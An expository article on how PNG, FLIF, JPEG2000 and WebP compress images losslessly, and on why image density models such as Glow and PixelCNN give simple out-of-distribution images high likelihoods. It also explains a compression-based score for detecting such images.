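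The coder also uses the fact that many combinations of Y, Co and Cg are impossible. If Y is 0, for instance, Co must lie between −3 and 3, so the coder assigns no probability to other values. For images with few colours, the encoder can also send a palette or a list of the colours that occur.

FLIF can then code the pixels in either of two orders. In the simple scan order, it codes the whole brightness channel row by row, then Co, then Cg. It predicts each value as the median of L, T and L + T − TL, where L, T and TL are the values to the left, above, and diagonally above-left (PNG's a, b and c). In the PNG example, the three candidates are 100, 120 and 118, so the prediction is 118.

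PNG's Paeth predictor and FLIF's predictor can differ only if TL lies strictly between L and T. If TL is lower than both L and T, both predictors give the larger of L and T, and if TL is higher than both, they give the smaller. When TL is in between, FLIF predicts L + T − TL, and Paeth predicts whichever of the three neighbours is closest to that value. On an even slope, FLIF's prediction is exact, while Paeth's can be slightly off. Next to a sharp edge, as in the example, Paeth can do better.

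FLIF's interlaced order starts from the top-left pixel and alternately fills in the missing rows and missing columns of an increasingly fine grid, so a decoder can show a coarse preview before the whole file arrives. This order also often lets the encoder use pixels on both sides of the one it is predicting. For a missing row, it can predict each pixel as the average of the pixels above and below, or as one of two medians that also involve the left neighbour.

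In a 32 × 32 image, the last two steps of the interlaced order fill in 256 and then 512 of the 1,024 pixels, and the encoder can predict these from pixels immediately on either side. It has to predict the other quarter from pixels at least two positions away, and the first few from pixels up to 16 rows or columns away. Interlacing usually makes PNG files slightly larger, but according to the specification it usually doesn't make FLIF files larger.

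### MANIAC, FLIF's adaptive coder

FLIF codes the residuals with MANIAC (Meta-Adaptive Near-zero Integer Arithmetic Coding), which splits each residual into a series of yes-or-no decisions and codes each one with an arithmetic coder.

Coding a residual of +5 takes seven yes-or-no decisions. The first two establish that the residual is not zero and that it is positive. The next three find the largest power of two that is no greater than 5, by rejecting 1 and 2 and accepting 4. The last two specify which of the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7 it is. A residual of 0 needs only the first decision.

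Every decision has its own probability, in steps of 1/4096, and the coder adjusts it after each use. The probability of a zero residual starts at 1000/4096, so a zero takes about 2 bits. In a flat area the probability can rise to 4095/4096, and a zero then takes 0.0004 bits. At that rate, the 3,072 residuals in a 32 × 32 colour image would take about 1 bit in total.

One set of probabilities for the whole image would be a poor compromise between a clear sky and a tree. MANIAC keeps several sets and uses a decision tree to pick one for each pixel. Each branching point in the tree compares one property of the pixel's surroundings with a threshold. In the scan order, these properties are:

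- the differences between neighbouring pairs among six already coded pixels, which are the two to the left, the two above, and the ones diagonally above to the left and right
- the predicted value, and which of the three candidates was the median
- the values that the decoder already has for the same pixel in earlier channels, such as its brightness when coding Co.

As a made-up example, a tree might first test whether L − TL is greater than 8. If it is, the pixel probably lies just below an edge, and the coder uses a set of probabilities that allows for large residuals. If it isn't, the tree might test the difference between T and the pixel to its right. The tests continue until the coder reaches a leaf, which has its own set of probabilities.

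The encoder builds one tree per channel for each image and writes the trees into the file. With many sets of probabilities, each set would be learned from few pixels, so the decoder starts with a single set and splits it gradually. Each branching point has a pixel count. The pixels that reach it share one set until that count is reached, and then each of the two branches gets a copy that adapts separately. FLIF's specification presents this as a way to combine fast learning early in the image with fine distinctions later.

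Each split in the tree takes up space in the file, because FLIF must store the number of a property, a counter between 1 and 512, and a threshold. Without compression, these would take about 3, 9 and 9 bits, or 21 bits in total, which is 0.007 bits per dimension for a 32 × 32 colour image. A split in one of its channels, which has 1,024 pixels, must therefore save at least about 0.02 bits per pixel to be worth including. In a 500 × 374 photograph, the required saving is about 0.0001 bits per pixel. FLIF can therefore fit a detailed model to a large image, but on a 32 × 32 image it is likely to stay closer to its starting probabilities.

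FLIF's fixed overhead is much smaller than PNG's. For a 32 × 32 still image, the main header and the marker for the pixel data take 9 bytes, and an optional checksum takes 4. Together they add about 0.03 bits per dimension. The list of transforms takes a few more bits in total.

### JPEG2000, lossless WebP and the end of FLIF

JPEG2000 and lossless WebP often appear in the same comparisons. JPEG2000 uses a wavelet transform instead of predicting pixels from their neighbours. The transform repeatedly splits an image into a half-size version and the details needed to restore the original. In lossless mode, JPEG2000 applies a reversible colour transform before the wavelet transform and codes the result with an adaptive arithmetic coder. Lossless WebP is closer to PNG because it also ends with LZ77 matching and Huffman coding, but it can subtract green from red and blue, choose among 14 predictors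 for each small block, and use different Huffman tables in different parts of the image.

FLIF is no longer under development. According to a copy of the project's README, FUIF succeeded FLIF, and JPEG XL then replaced both. JPEG XL combines FUIF with another format, Pik. JPEG XL's lossless mode still uses a decision tree over local properties to choose probabilities, but its code lengths will differ from FLIF's.

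On larger images, FLIF compresses better than PNG, JPEG2000 and WebP but takes much longer. *Challenges and Solutions in Selecting Optimal Lossless Data Compression Algorithms* (Rahman and Rabbi, 2025) reprints an earlier comparison on high-resolution photographs from the DIV2K dataset. PNG used 4.73 bits per dimension, JPEG2000 3.47, WebP 3.45 and FLIF 3.29. FLIF took 1.72 seconds to encode an image, compared with 0.21 seconds for PNG.

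### How local each format is

PNG's filters use only three neighbouring pixels, all within the four-pixel context of Zhang and colleagues' smallest local model, which has horizon h = 1. DEFLATE then adds two kinds of dependence on distant pixels.

The Huffman table is fitted to the residuals of the whole image, so the number of bits used to code a residual in the top-left corner depends on how common that value is in the rest of the image.

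Second, the matcher can copy from anywhere in the previous 32,768 bytes. A 32 × 32 colour image has only 3,104 filtered bytes, so it can reach any earlier part of the image. In a 500 × 374 colour photograph, it can reach back about 21 rows.

The matcher can help a lot on images with exact repeats. Suppose the right half of a 32 × 32 image is a copy of the left half, and both contain heavy noise. With the Sub filter, the last 45 bytes of each row repeat the bytes 48 positions earlier. One match covers them in 19 bits with the built-in table, compared with 360 bits for 45 literals at 8 bits each. FLIF has no matcher for such an image, so it codes the noise twice, and PNG can give the image a far higher probability than FLIF. Such repeats are rare in photographs, apart from runs of zeros in flat areas.

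FLIF uses neighbours slightly further away than PNG does. In the scan order, the six pixels it uses all fall within the 12-pixel context of a local model with h = 2. But its probabilities adapt to every earlier pixel that reached the same leaf of the tree, and the tree depends on the whole image. FLIF is therefore best described as a local model that the encoder fits to each image separately, writing part of the fitted model into the file. Under FLIF, a textured patch takes fewer bits if the image has already contained a lot of similar texture, whereas a strictly local model with fixed parameters would give the patch the same probability in any image.

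PNG and FLIF are not strictly local models, but neither can represent what an image shows. FLIF learns how large the residuals tend to be next to an edge, but it has to relearn this for each file.

### Compression rates on small images

Zhang and colleagues compare the four formats in bits per dimension on six sets of images. For CelebA, they use the first 10,000 faces, cropped to the central 150 pixels and shrunk to 32 × 32.

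| Format | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | ImageNet, about 500 × 374 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 5.87 | 5.68 | 6.62 | 6.58 | 5.71 | 5.12 |
| JPEG2000 | 5.56 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 5.60 | 5.10 | 3.74 |
| WebP | 4.61 | 3.04 | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.64 | 3.66 |
| FLIF | 4.19 | 2.93 | 4.44 | 4.52 | 4.19 | 3.51 |

FLIF produces the shortest codes in every column. All four formats need more bits for faces than for CIFAR-10 photographs, even though a face on a blurred background may look simpler. This is likely because the images were shrunk, which also raises the bit rates for ImageNet photographs.

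The formats differ most on the house numbers in SVHN. JPEG2000, WebP and FLIF use 1.46, 1.57 and 1.26 fewer bits per dimension on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, but PNG uses only 0.19 fewer. In OOD detection, a compressor can correct for the higher likelihood a density model gives house numbers only if it also codes them in fewer bits. Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN uses 0.99 fewer bits per dimension on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and subtracting the average PNG lengths in the table would cancel only about a fifth of that gap.

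PNG's fixed bytes can't be the reason, because they are the same for both sets.

Whole-bit codewords are also an unlikely explanation. The minimum of 1 bit per literal matters only if most residuals are almost certain, and a rate of 5.68 bits is far above it. WebP also uses Huffman codes, yet it separates the two sets better than any other format in the table.

PNG's treatment of colour could partly explain the narrow gap. A house number on a painted wall often has one tint with small changes in brightness, as in the example with residuals of 3, 3 and 3. PNG codes each change three times, while the other formats code it roughly once. An encoder can store an exactly grey image as a single channel, but not one that is only nearly grey. CIFAR-10 photographs also have correlated colours, so this explanation works only if the correlation is stronger in SVHN.

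Another possible reason is that a small PNG file usually has one Huffman table for the whole image. Suppose half of an image is flat, with residuals of 0 and 1 equally likely, and the other half is busy, with 64 other equally likely residuals. Separate tables would need 1 bit per residual in the flat half and 6 bits in the busy half, or 3.5 bits on average. A shared table has to divide its probability between the two halves, so it needs 2 and 7 bits, or 4.5 on average. Digits on a plain wall probably fit this pattern better than photographs with texture throughout.

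However, the encoder's settings may matter more than either of these. Zhang and colleagues don't say which PNG encoder they used or how it chose its filters. An encoder that leaves many rows unfiltered would hide most of the difference between smooth and busy images, because Huffman code lengths depend only on how often each value occurs. In the eight-pixel example, two rows differ only in the order of their values, so without a filter Huffman coding would give them the same length.

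Two other results for FLIF suggest that settings matter this much. On ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64, Zhang and colleagues list 4.19 bits per dimension, while the compression ratio that Rahman and Rabbi reprint from another study is equivalent to 4.54. The same two sources agree to within 0.03 for PNG and WebP. The difference of 0.35 for FLIF is nearly twice the difference between PNG's rates for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

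The second result comes from Zhang and colleagues' own paper, which quotes another group's tests of a detector that subtracts PNG's code length from a density model's negative log-likelihood and treats images with a high remainder as OOD. With models trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.754 for Glow and 0.823 for a PixelCNN. These values are hard to reconcile with the PNG rates in the table. Subtracting those rates from the PixelCNN's averages leaves −2.75 for CIFAR-10 and −3.55 for SVHN, so the typical house number would get a lower OOD score than the typical photograph, and the AUROC would probably be below 0.5. The other group's PNG files for SVHN must have been shorter relative to those for CIFAR-10, by about 1 bit per dimension or more. Two papers that both subtract a PNG code length may therefore be using quite different reference models.

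## Evidence that local pixel statistics dominate image likelihoods

PNG and FLIF can't represent what an image shows, so subtracting their code lengths can correct a density model only if the misleading part of its likelihood comes mainly from relations between pixels. Experiments published between 2019 and 2021 suggest that it does, and that nearby pixels determine most of the likelihood.

### Simpler images get higher likelihoods

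Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihoods of twelve image sets, including Omniglot (handwritten characters), FaceScrub (faces), TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and TrafficSign (German road signs). They also made two synthetic sets. Each Noise image has 3,072 independent random values, and each Constant image is filled with a single random colour. The table lists each set's average negative log-likelihood per dimension under PixelCNN++.

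| Image set | Negative log-likelihood per dimension |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 |
| Omniglot | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.83 |
| SVHN | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (test images) | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.27 |
| CelebA | 2.42 |
| FaceScrub | 2.43 |
| TinyImageNet | 2.51 |
| TrafficSign | 2.51 |
| Noise | 8.22 |

These values are probably not in bits per dimension, although the paper gives that as the unit. PixelCNN++ normally reaches 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so 2.21 would be implausibly good. If the values are in nats, 2.21 corresponds to 3.19 bits, which is much closer to 2.92. The unit doesn't affect the order of the values.

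The five sets that are more probable than the CIFAR-10 test images contain plain colours, characters or clothes on an empty black background, and house numbers. Apart from Noise, the least probable sets have colourful images with detailed backgrounds. Similarity in subject matter doesn't explain this order. TinyImageNet shares some classes of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10 but is among the least probable sets, while handwritten characters are among the most probable.

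To vary simplicity directly, Serrà and colleagues divided the Noise images into square blocks and replaced every pixel in a block with the block's average colour. They used blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, so the number of independent values in an image fell from 3,072 to 768, 192, 48, 12 and 3. The log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew.

However, averaging also moves the colours towards mid-grey. Random values between 0 and 255 have a standard deviation of about 74, and averaging over blocks 32 pixels wide reduces it to about 2. The experiment therefore lowers both contrast and detail, and either change could raise the likelihood. Comparing Constant with Noise avoids this problem. In both sets, every pixel value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, so the mean and variance at each pixel are the same. The sets differ only in whether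 the pixels within an image match, and they are at opposite ends of the table.

Serrà and colleagues also compressed the images and compared the code lengths with the log-likelihoods. Across all the datasets combined, the Pearson correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. The choice of compressor (PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF) made little difference to the correlation. A straight-line fit to the code length accounts for 92% of the variance in log-likelihood at a correlation of −0.96 and 56% at −0.75.

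These correlations cover images ranging from plain colours to pure noise, and such extremes tend to strengthen a correlation, so the link could be considerably weaker among photographs alone. Serrà and colleagues also tested the code length alone as an OOD score, treating longer codes as more suspect, and their results suggest the same. Against CIFAR-10, its AUROC for SVHN was 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 for both models' negative log-likelihoods. For road signs it was 0.356, compared with 0.609 for Glow, and for CelebA faces it was 0.414, compared with 0.621. A road sign therefore usually compresses to a shorter code than a CIFAR-10 photograph, but Glow usually assigns it a lower likelihood. If the correlation were perfect, subtracting the code length would leave no information for a detector to use.

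### Pixel differences, patches and Fourier amplitudes

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* that convolutional density models mostly learn relations between nearby pixels that all natural images share. They tested this by using several much simpler models in place of Glow.

The simplest stand-in is a histogram of local pixel differences. Each difference is a pixel's value minus the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and the histogram uses 100 equal bins to estimate how common each difference is. An image's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its differences. This is not a true likelihood, because each pixel serves both as a value to predict and as context for its neighbours. Even so, the score's Spearman correlation with Glow likelihoods, which measures how well the two rankings agree, was above 0.83 for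 Glows trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images. The differences centre on zero in all three datasets, with the sharpest peak for SVHN, so the histogram also gives higher scores to house numbers. Since the correlation covers SVHN and CIFAR-10 images together, some of it may reflect only the gap between the two datasets.

A second stand-in was a small Glow that cuts a 32 × 32 image into 16 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, computes the likelihood of each patch independently and adds up the log-likelihoods. It can't represent relations between pixels in different patches, so it can't capture the overall shape of an animal or a truck. Its likelihoods had a correlation above 0.95 with those of full Glow networks.

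Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested whether likelihood depends on what an image shows. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The amplitudes determine how similar pixels are on average at each distance and direction. The phases determine where the waves line up to form edges and outlines. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another and transformed the result back into an image. The mixed image looked much more like the one that supplied the phases. However, its likelihood under Glow had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

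This experiment separates average pixel relations from recognisable content, but it doesn't separate short-range relations from long-range ones, because the amplitudes describe relations at every distance. The evidence that short-range relations are enough comes from the histogram and patch results.

### Glow networks trained on different images

If all natural images share the same local pixel statistics, the choice of training images should have little effect on a model's likelihoods. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and the likelihoods from every pair of networks had a correlation above 0.96. For networks trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST, the correlation was 0.85.

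The absolute likelihoods were also close. A Glow trained on a million random images from Tiny Images needed 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, and one trained on CIFAR-10 itself needed 3.40, a difference of only about 30 bits per image. Excluding the CIFAR images from Tiny Images did not change the results substantially. The gap was larger for the house numbers in SVHN, where the Tiny Images model needed 2.34 bits per dimension and one trained on SVHN needed 2.07, a difference of about 830 bits per image. What a model learns from SVHN is therefore at least partly specific to SVHN.

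Glow produces its output in three stages, called scales. For a small colour image, the first scale outputs 1,536 values and the other two output 768 each. The log-likelihood is the sum of the three scales' contributions, which Schirrmeister and colleagues compared separately. Between networks trained on different datasets, the full likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.99, but the last scale's contributions had an average correlation of only 0.26. When the researchers swapped the last-scale values of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image and ran the network backwards, each resulting image took the class of the image that supplied its last-scale values. The last scale therefore encodes object shape, but the contributions of the first two scales vary over a much wider range and dominate the total.

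Another experiment replaced the convolutional networks inside Glow with fully connected ones, in which every output can depend on every input and nearby pixels have no special role. When trained on FashionMNIST, this version needed 4.8 bits per dimension, compared with 2.9 for the convolutional Glow, but it was much better at detecting MNIST digits, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.15. The correlation between the likelihoods of models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST also fell to −0.2 when both used fully connected networks.

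The fully connected version also has 8 steps per scale where Glow has 32, and its large linear layers that mix the values stay at their random starting settings. The researchers made both changes to make training faster and more stable. The extra 1.9 bits per dimension add up to about 1,500 bits per image, so this is a weak density model. A model can therefore fit its data badly and still rank this pair of sets fairly well. Because the two models differ in several ways, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the convolutions.

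### A model restricted to nearby pixels

Zhang and colleagues tested the local explanation more directly with their local autoregressive model, in which each pixel depends only on neighbours within a horizon h. It has the form

p(x) = Π p(xᵢⱼ | Nₕ(i, j))

where the product runs over all pixels and xᵢⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j. The context Nₕ(i, j) contains 2h(h + 1) pixels, or 24 for h = 3. Pixels outside the image count as 0.

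The model is a modified PixelCNN. Its first layer covers a window 2h + 1 pixels wide, with the pixels that are not yet coded masked out. All later layers use 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each position separately and so never widen the context. In a full PixelCNN, the later layers use 3 × 3 convolutions, and each one widens the context. The table compares the two models in bits per dimension, using a horizon of h = 3.

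| Trained on | Tested on | Full PixelCNN | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.48 | 2.44 |

The full model's wider context saves 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 400 bits per image, and nothing on SVHN. The gap between the two datasets is 0.99 bits per dimension under the full model, or about 3,000 bits per image, and 1.12 under the local model. The local model, which predicts each pixel from 24 neighbours, therefore reproduces the whole reversal and makes it slightly larger. Its samples have locally consistent textures but no recognisable objects.

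The 400-bit gain from distant pixels is specific to this PixelCNN, and a stronger model might gain more. PixelCNN++ reaches 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, about 1,000 bits per image fewer than the local model, although some of that improvement may come from better use of nearby pixels.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the horizon. The rate for FashionMNIST fell from 3.17 bits per dimension at h = 1 to 2.93 at h = 2 and 2.89 at h = 3, then levelled off at 2.88. Under the same models, the rate for MNIST reached its minimum of 1.48 at h = 2 and rose to 1.51 at h = 5. They conclude that image sets don't share non-local features and that fitting such features makes a model worse on other sets. But the increase on MNIST is only 0.03, and they report a standard deviation of 0.02 between training runs for their colour models, so the harm is uncertain.

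In the paper's experiments on colour images, widening the horizon did no harm. With smaller models trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the horizon h from 2 to 5 lowered the rate from 3.38 to 3.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.21 to 2.15 on SVHN. The SVHN rate stayed within 0.01 from h = 3 onwards. The same comparison lists a rate of about 4.07 for CelebA, but this row probably belongs to ImageNet, since the paper elsewhere gives the same model 3.37 on CelebA and 4.07 on downsized ImageNet images.

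### Pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to the lower variance of SVHN's pixel values. An explanation based on local pixel statistics leads to many of the same predictions. For instance, fading an image towards grey reduces both its variance and the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The explanations make different predictions for images that have the same variance but a different arrangement of pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues' simplified formula contains only the variance in each colour channel, so it predicts the same average likelihood for Constant and Noise, but their averages under PixelCNN++ were 0.25 and 8.22. The formula applies to a restricted Glow, not to PixelCNN++. However, the two sets were also at opposite ends of the likelihood range under the Glow that Serrà and colleagues trained, so variance alone does not explain the likelihoods.

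If the formula included the covariance between different pixels, it could distinguish Constant from Noise. It would also fit the Fourier experiment, because the amplitudes contain the same information as the average covariance between pixels at each distance. In practice, it would be close to the local account, since pixel correlations in photographs are strongest between neighbours.

### The structure of flows

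Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into the latent term, log p(z), and the volume term, the log-determinant. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was higher for SVHN and outweighed this difference. They then trained a Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them, so that the volume term is the same for every image. This model still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, so the volume term can't be the root cause.

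Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the cause in the coupling layers. A coupling layer can easily predict one half of the values from the other in smooth regions, so images with large smooth regions get high likelihoods. This is compatible with the local account and describes one way local smoothness could affect a flow's likelihoods.

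Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) point out in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that coupling layers can't be the only cause, because PixelCNN has none and shows the same reversal. The fully connected Glow is also evidence against a purely structural explanation, because it keeps the coupling layers but usually ranks digits and clothing in the right order. The failing models all predict nearby pixels well.

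### Image complexity and latent density

Osada and colleagues have their own explanation, which is that a flow maps simple images to dense regions of its latent distribution. Their argument starts from the inequality

(ε²/L²) · (1 − P) ≤ C₁ · exp(C(x))

Here C(x) is the JPEG2000 code length of image x in bits per dimension, and C₁ is a constant. P is the probability of a ball of radius ε around the latent vector z, and L limits how much the flow can stretch distances near z. For a simple image the right side is small, so P or L must be large. Osada and colleagues take a large P to mean that z lies in a dense region, which for a Gaussian is near the origin, and this raises the latent term. A large L allows a larger volume term, and an increase in either term would raise the likelihood.

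They derived the inequality by assuming that images around x follow a Gaussian distribution. To support the general case, they decoded random points near z with a trained Glow model and found that the mean squared change in the image grew roughly exponentially with the image's code length.

They then tested the prediction on five types of flow trained on CIFAR-10. The test images were pooled noise, as in Serrà and colleagues' experiment, and 1,024 CIFAR-10 images either simplified by pooling or made more complex with small patches of weak noise. In all ten combinations of flow and image type, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the origin. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term rose as the images became simpler.

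The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the probability lies at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin. A small ball has a probability close to 0 wherever its centre is, so 1 − P would barely change if z moved towards the origin. In the derivation, however, P seems to refer only to points drawn from a small region around z. A large P then means these points cluster together, but the region need not be near the origin.

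SVHN is also an awkward case for this explanation because its latent vectors lie at almost the same distance from the origin as those of CIFAR-10, around 55.4. Osada and colleagues argue that SVHN images would lie further out if they were less simple, and that their simplicity happens to bring them back to this distance. They have no independent measurement of where the images would lie without this effect, so their explanation fits the result but did not predict it.

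They also argue that the explanation extends to PixelCNN++, which they treat as a single-layer flow. As part of their evidence, they report that adding the code length as a second variable greatly improves on detection by likelihood alone. But the improvement is hard to judge because the baseline figures look reversed. They report an AUROC of 0.834 for SVHN using the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, where Serrà and colleagues found 0.083. For CIFAR-10 images under a PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN, they report 0.019, where Schirrmeister and colleagues found 0.979.

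Osada and colleagues agree with the local account that smooth images get high likelihoods, but they attribute this to the concentration of latent density rather than to any particular network structure. The fully connected Glow counts against this view because it also has a Gaussian latent distribution.

Their experiments can't separate complexity from local smoothness, because JPEG2000 mostly measures local smoothness. A better test would be a noisy image whose right half copies its left half, like the one that PNG codes in far fewer bits than FLIF. It is simpler than an image with independent noise in both halves, but its neighbouring pixels are just as irregular. Its likelihood should be clearly higher than that of ordinary noise if complexity matters, and about the same if only local relations matter. Neither Serrà and colleagues nor Osada and colleagues tested such images.

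### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, propose an explanation for why a model trained on photographs assigns higher likelihoods to simple images than to photographs but never generates simple images when sampled. They argue that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. They measure thinness by the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying in the high-density region.

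There are only 256³, or 2^24, Constant images. If PixelCNN++ assigns 0.25 bits per dimension to each, each has a probability of about 2^−768, and together they have a probability of about 2^−744. If the table is in natural-logarithm units, the total is smaller still. A single Constant image is thousands of binary orders of magnitude more probable than a single photograph, but there are so many more possible photographs that the model will in practice never generate a Constant image.

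Intrinsic dimension and local smoothness mostly pick out the same images. In the pooling experiment, for example, the number of independent values fell from 3,072 to 3 as the images became smoother. The local and geometric explanations can both be true, because the first identifies which pixel relations raise the likelihood and the second explains why an image with a high likelihood need not be a typical sample. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension from the trained model itself and combine it with the likelihood, so their detector needs neither a compressor nor a second density model.

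## Subtracting the compressed size from the model's code length

Serrà and colleagues turn the link between likelihood and code length into a detector with a single subtraction. Their score for an image x is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − |C(x)|/d

where p(x) is the probability that the trained density model gives the image, |C(x)| is the number of bits in the compressed image, and d is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image). Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher score marks an image as more likely to be OOD.

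The first term is the length of a code built from the trained model, so S measures how many more bits per dimension that code uses than the compressor does. Suppose a model uses 2.5 bits per dimension for each of two images. If FLIF uses 3.5 for one and 2.0 for the other, their scores are −1.0 and +0.5. The image with the higher score is so simple that almost any image model would assign it a high probability, so its high likelihood is weak evidence that it resembles the training data.

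Serrà and colleagues measured code lengths with OpenCV's PNG and JPEG2000 encoders, setting PNG to its highest compression level, and with the public FLIF encoder. They excluded file headers. They also tried using the shortest of the three codes for each image, which is still a valid code because naming the chosen format takes at most two extra bits per image. This made no clear difference, since FLIF was almost always the shortest.

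### The score as a likelihood ratio

The subtraction has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that an image came either from the trained model M or from the compressor's distribution M₀, which gives the image the probability 2^(−|C(x)|). Bayes' rule compares the two explanations:

p(M₀ | x) / p(M | x) = [p(x | M₀) · p(M₀)] / [p(x | M) · p(M)]

If both explanations are equally likely in advance, the priors p(M₀) and p(M) cancel. The base-2 logarithm of the remaining likelihood ratio is −log₂ p(x | M) − |C(x)|, which is d times S(x). A positive score means that the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does.

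Assuming equal priors hardly matters here, even though most users expect few OOD images. If one image in 1,000 is OOD, the prior odds shift the total by log₂ 999, or about 10 bits (0.003 bits per dimension). A score of 0.01 bits per dimension already amounts to 31 bits, or odds of nearly two billion to one.

The assumption that OOD images come from the compressor's distribution is more doubtful. An image drawn at random from that distribution would probably look like patchy texture, as samples from local models do, rather than a house number. For a house number, the ratio therefore compares two distributions that the image did not come from.

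Serrà and colleagues still expect the comparison to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and they appeal to Occam's razor. They describe the trained model as a simpler version of the compressor, specialised for one kind of data. A simple unfamiliar image should get a short code from the compressor, which corrects for its high likelihood under the trained model. A complex unfamiliar image should be improbable under both models, but less so under the compressor. Only images like the training data should get a shorter code from the trained model. The last two claims imply that the compressor gives every unfamiliar image a shorter code than the trained model does, which can be tested by measuring code lengths.

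### Atypical sequences

The idea of detecting anomalies by comparing two code lengths is older than the score S. Serrà and colleagues cite work by Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton on "atypicality", which mainly concerns sequences of bits. In that work, a sequence is atypical if a code of its own describes it in fewer bits than the best code for typical sequences.

Suppose, for example, that typical sequences come from a fair coin. The best code for them uses one bit per toss, so 100 tosses take 100 bits. Another code first gives the number of heads, which takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, and then identifies the sequence among those with that many heads. With 90 heads there are about 1.7 × 10^13 such sequences, so this code takes 6.7 + 44.0 = 50.7 bits, about 49 fewer than the coin's code, and the sequence is clearly atypical. With 50 heads it takes 6.7 + 96.3 = 103 bits, three more than the coin's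 code, and the sequence counts as typical.

In this example, zero is a natural threshold for the difference in length because the code for typical sequences is the best one for a fair coin, and the alternative is within a few bits of the best code for a biased coin, whatever the bias. S makes the same comparison with a neural network as the typical code and PNG or FLIF as the alternative, but neither has such a guarantee. Serrà and colleagues considered the earlier method hard to extend to generative models because its implementation relies on strong parametric assumptions.

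### Entropy and divergence

Suppose images come from a source Q that produces image x with probability q(x). The average negative log-likelihood under a model p splits into two parts:

average of −log₂ p(x) = average of −log₂ q(x) + average of log₂ (q(x)/p(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy of Q, H(Q). The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to the model, KL(Q, p), which is the average number of extra bits needed to code images from Q with a code designed for p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same.

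*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this split to explain the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may waste many bits on house numbers, but their total code length can still be smaller than that of photographs if their entropy is much lower. In principle, this can happen even if the model matches the training data perfectly.

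The split concerns averages, and a lower average doesn't show that most house numbers get a higher log-likelihood than most photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. Let μ be the average amount by which an OOD image's log-likelihood exceeds that of a training-type image, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference. If μ is positive, the OOD image has the higher log-likelihood with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². If μ is four times σ, that probability is at least 15/16.

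The score S subtracts a second average. The compressor is also a probability model, r(x) = 2^(−|C(x)|), so its average code length on Q is H(Q) + KL(Q, r). The entropy cancels:

average of d · S(x) = KL(Q, p) − KL(Q, r)

In a made-up example, a source produces a plain grey image 1% of the time and otherwise one of 1,024 equally likely photographs. A perfect model of this source needs log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits for the grey image and 10.0 bits for each photograph. A second source produces only the grey image, so the model gives its output a higher probability than any photograph. A reference code uses 1 bit for the grey image and 11 bits for each photograph. Subtracting these lengths gives the grey image a score of 6.6 − 1 = +5.6 bits and each photograph 10.0 − 11 = −1.0 bits, which correctly ranks the grey image as more out-of-distribution. The second source has zero entropy, so its divergences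 from the model and the reference equal the code lengths of 6.6 bits and 1 bit, and its score is the difference between them.

However, the entropy cancels for any reference, including a useless one. For example, if a reference gives every image 8 bits per dimension, subtracting it from the negative log-likelihoods leaves the ranking unchanged, so house numbers still look more familiar than photographs. The entropy still affects the difference because this reference's divergence is 8 bits per dimension minus the entropy of the source.

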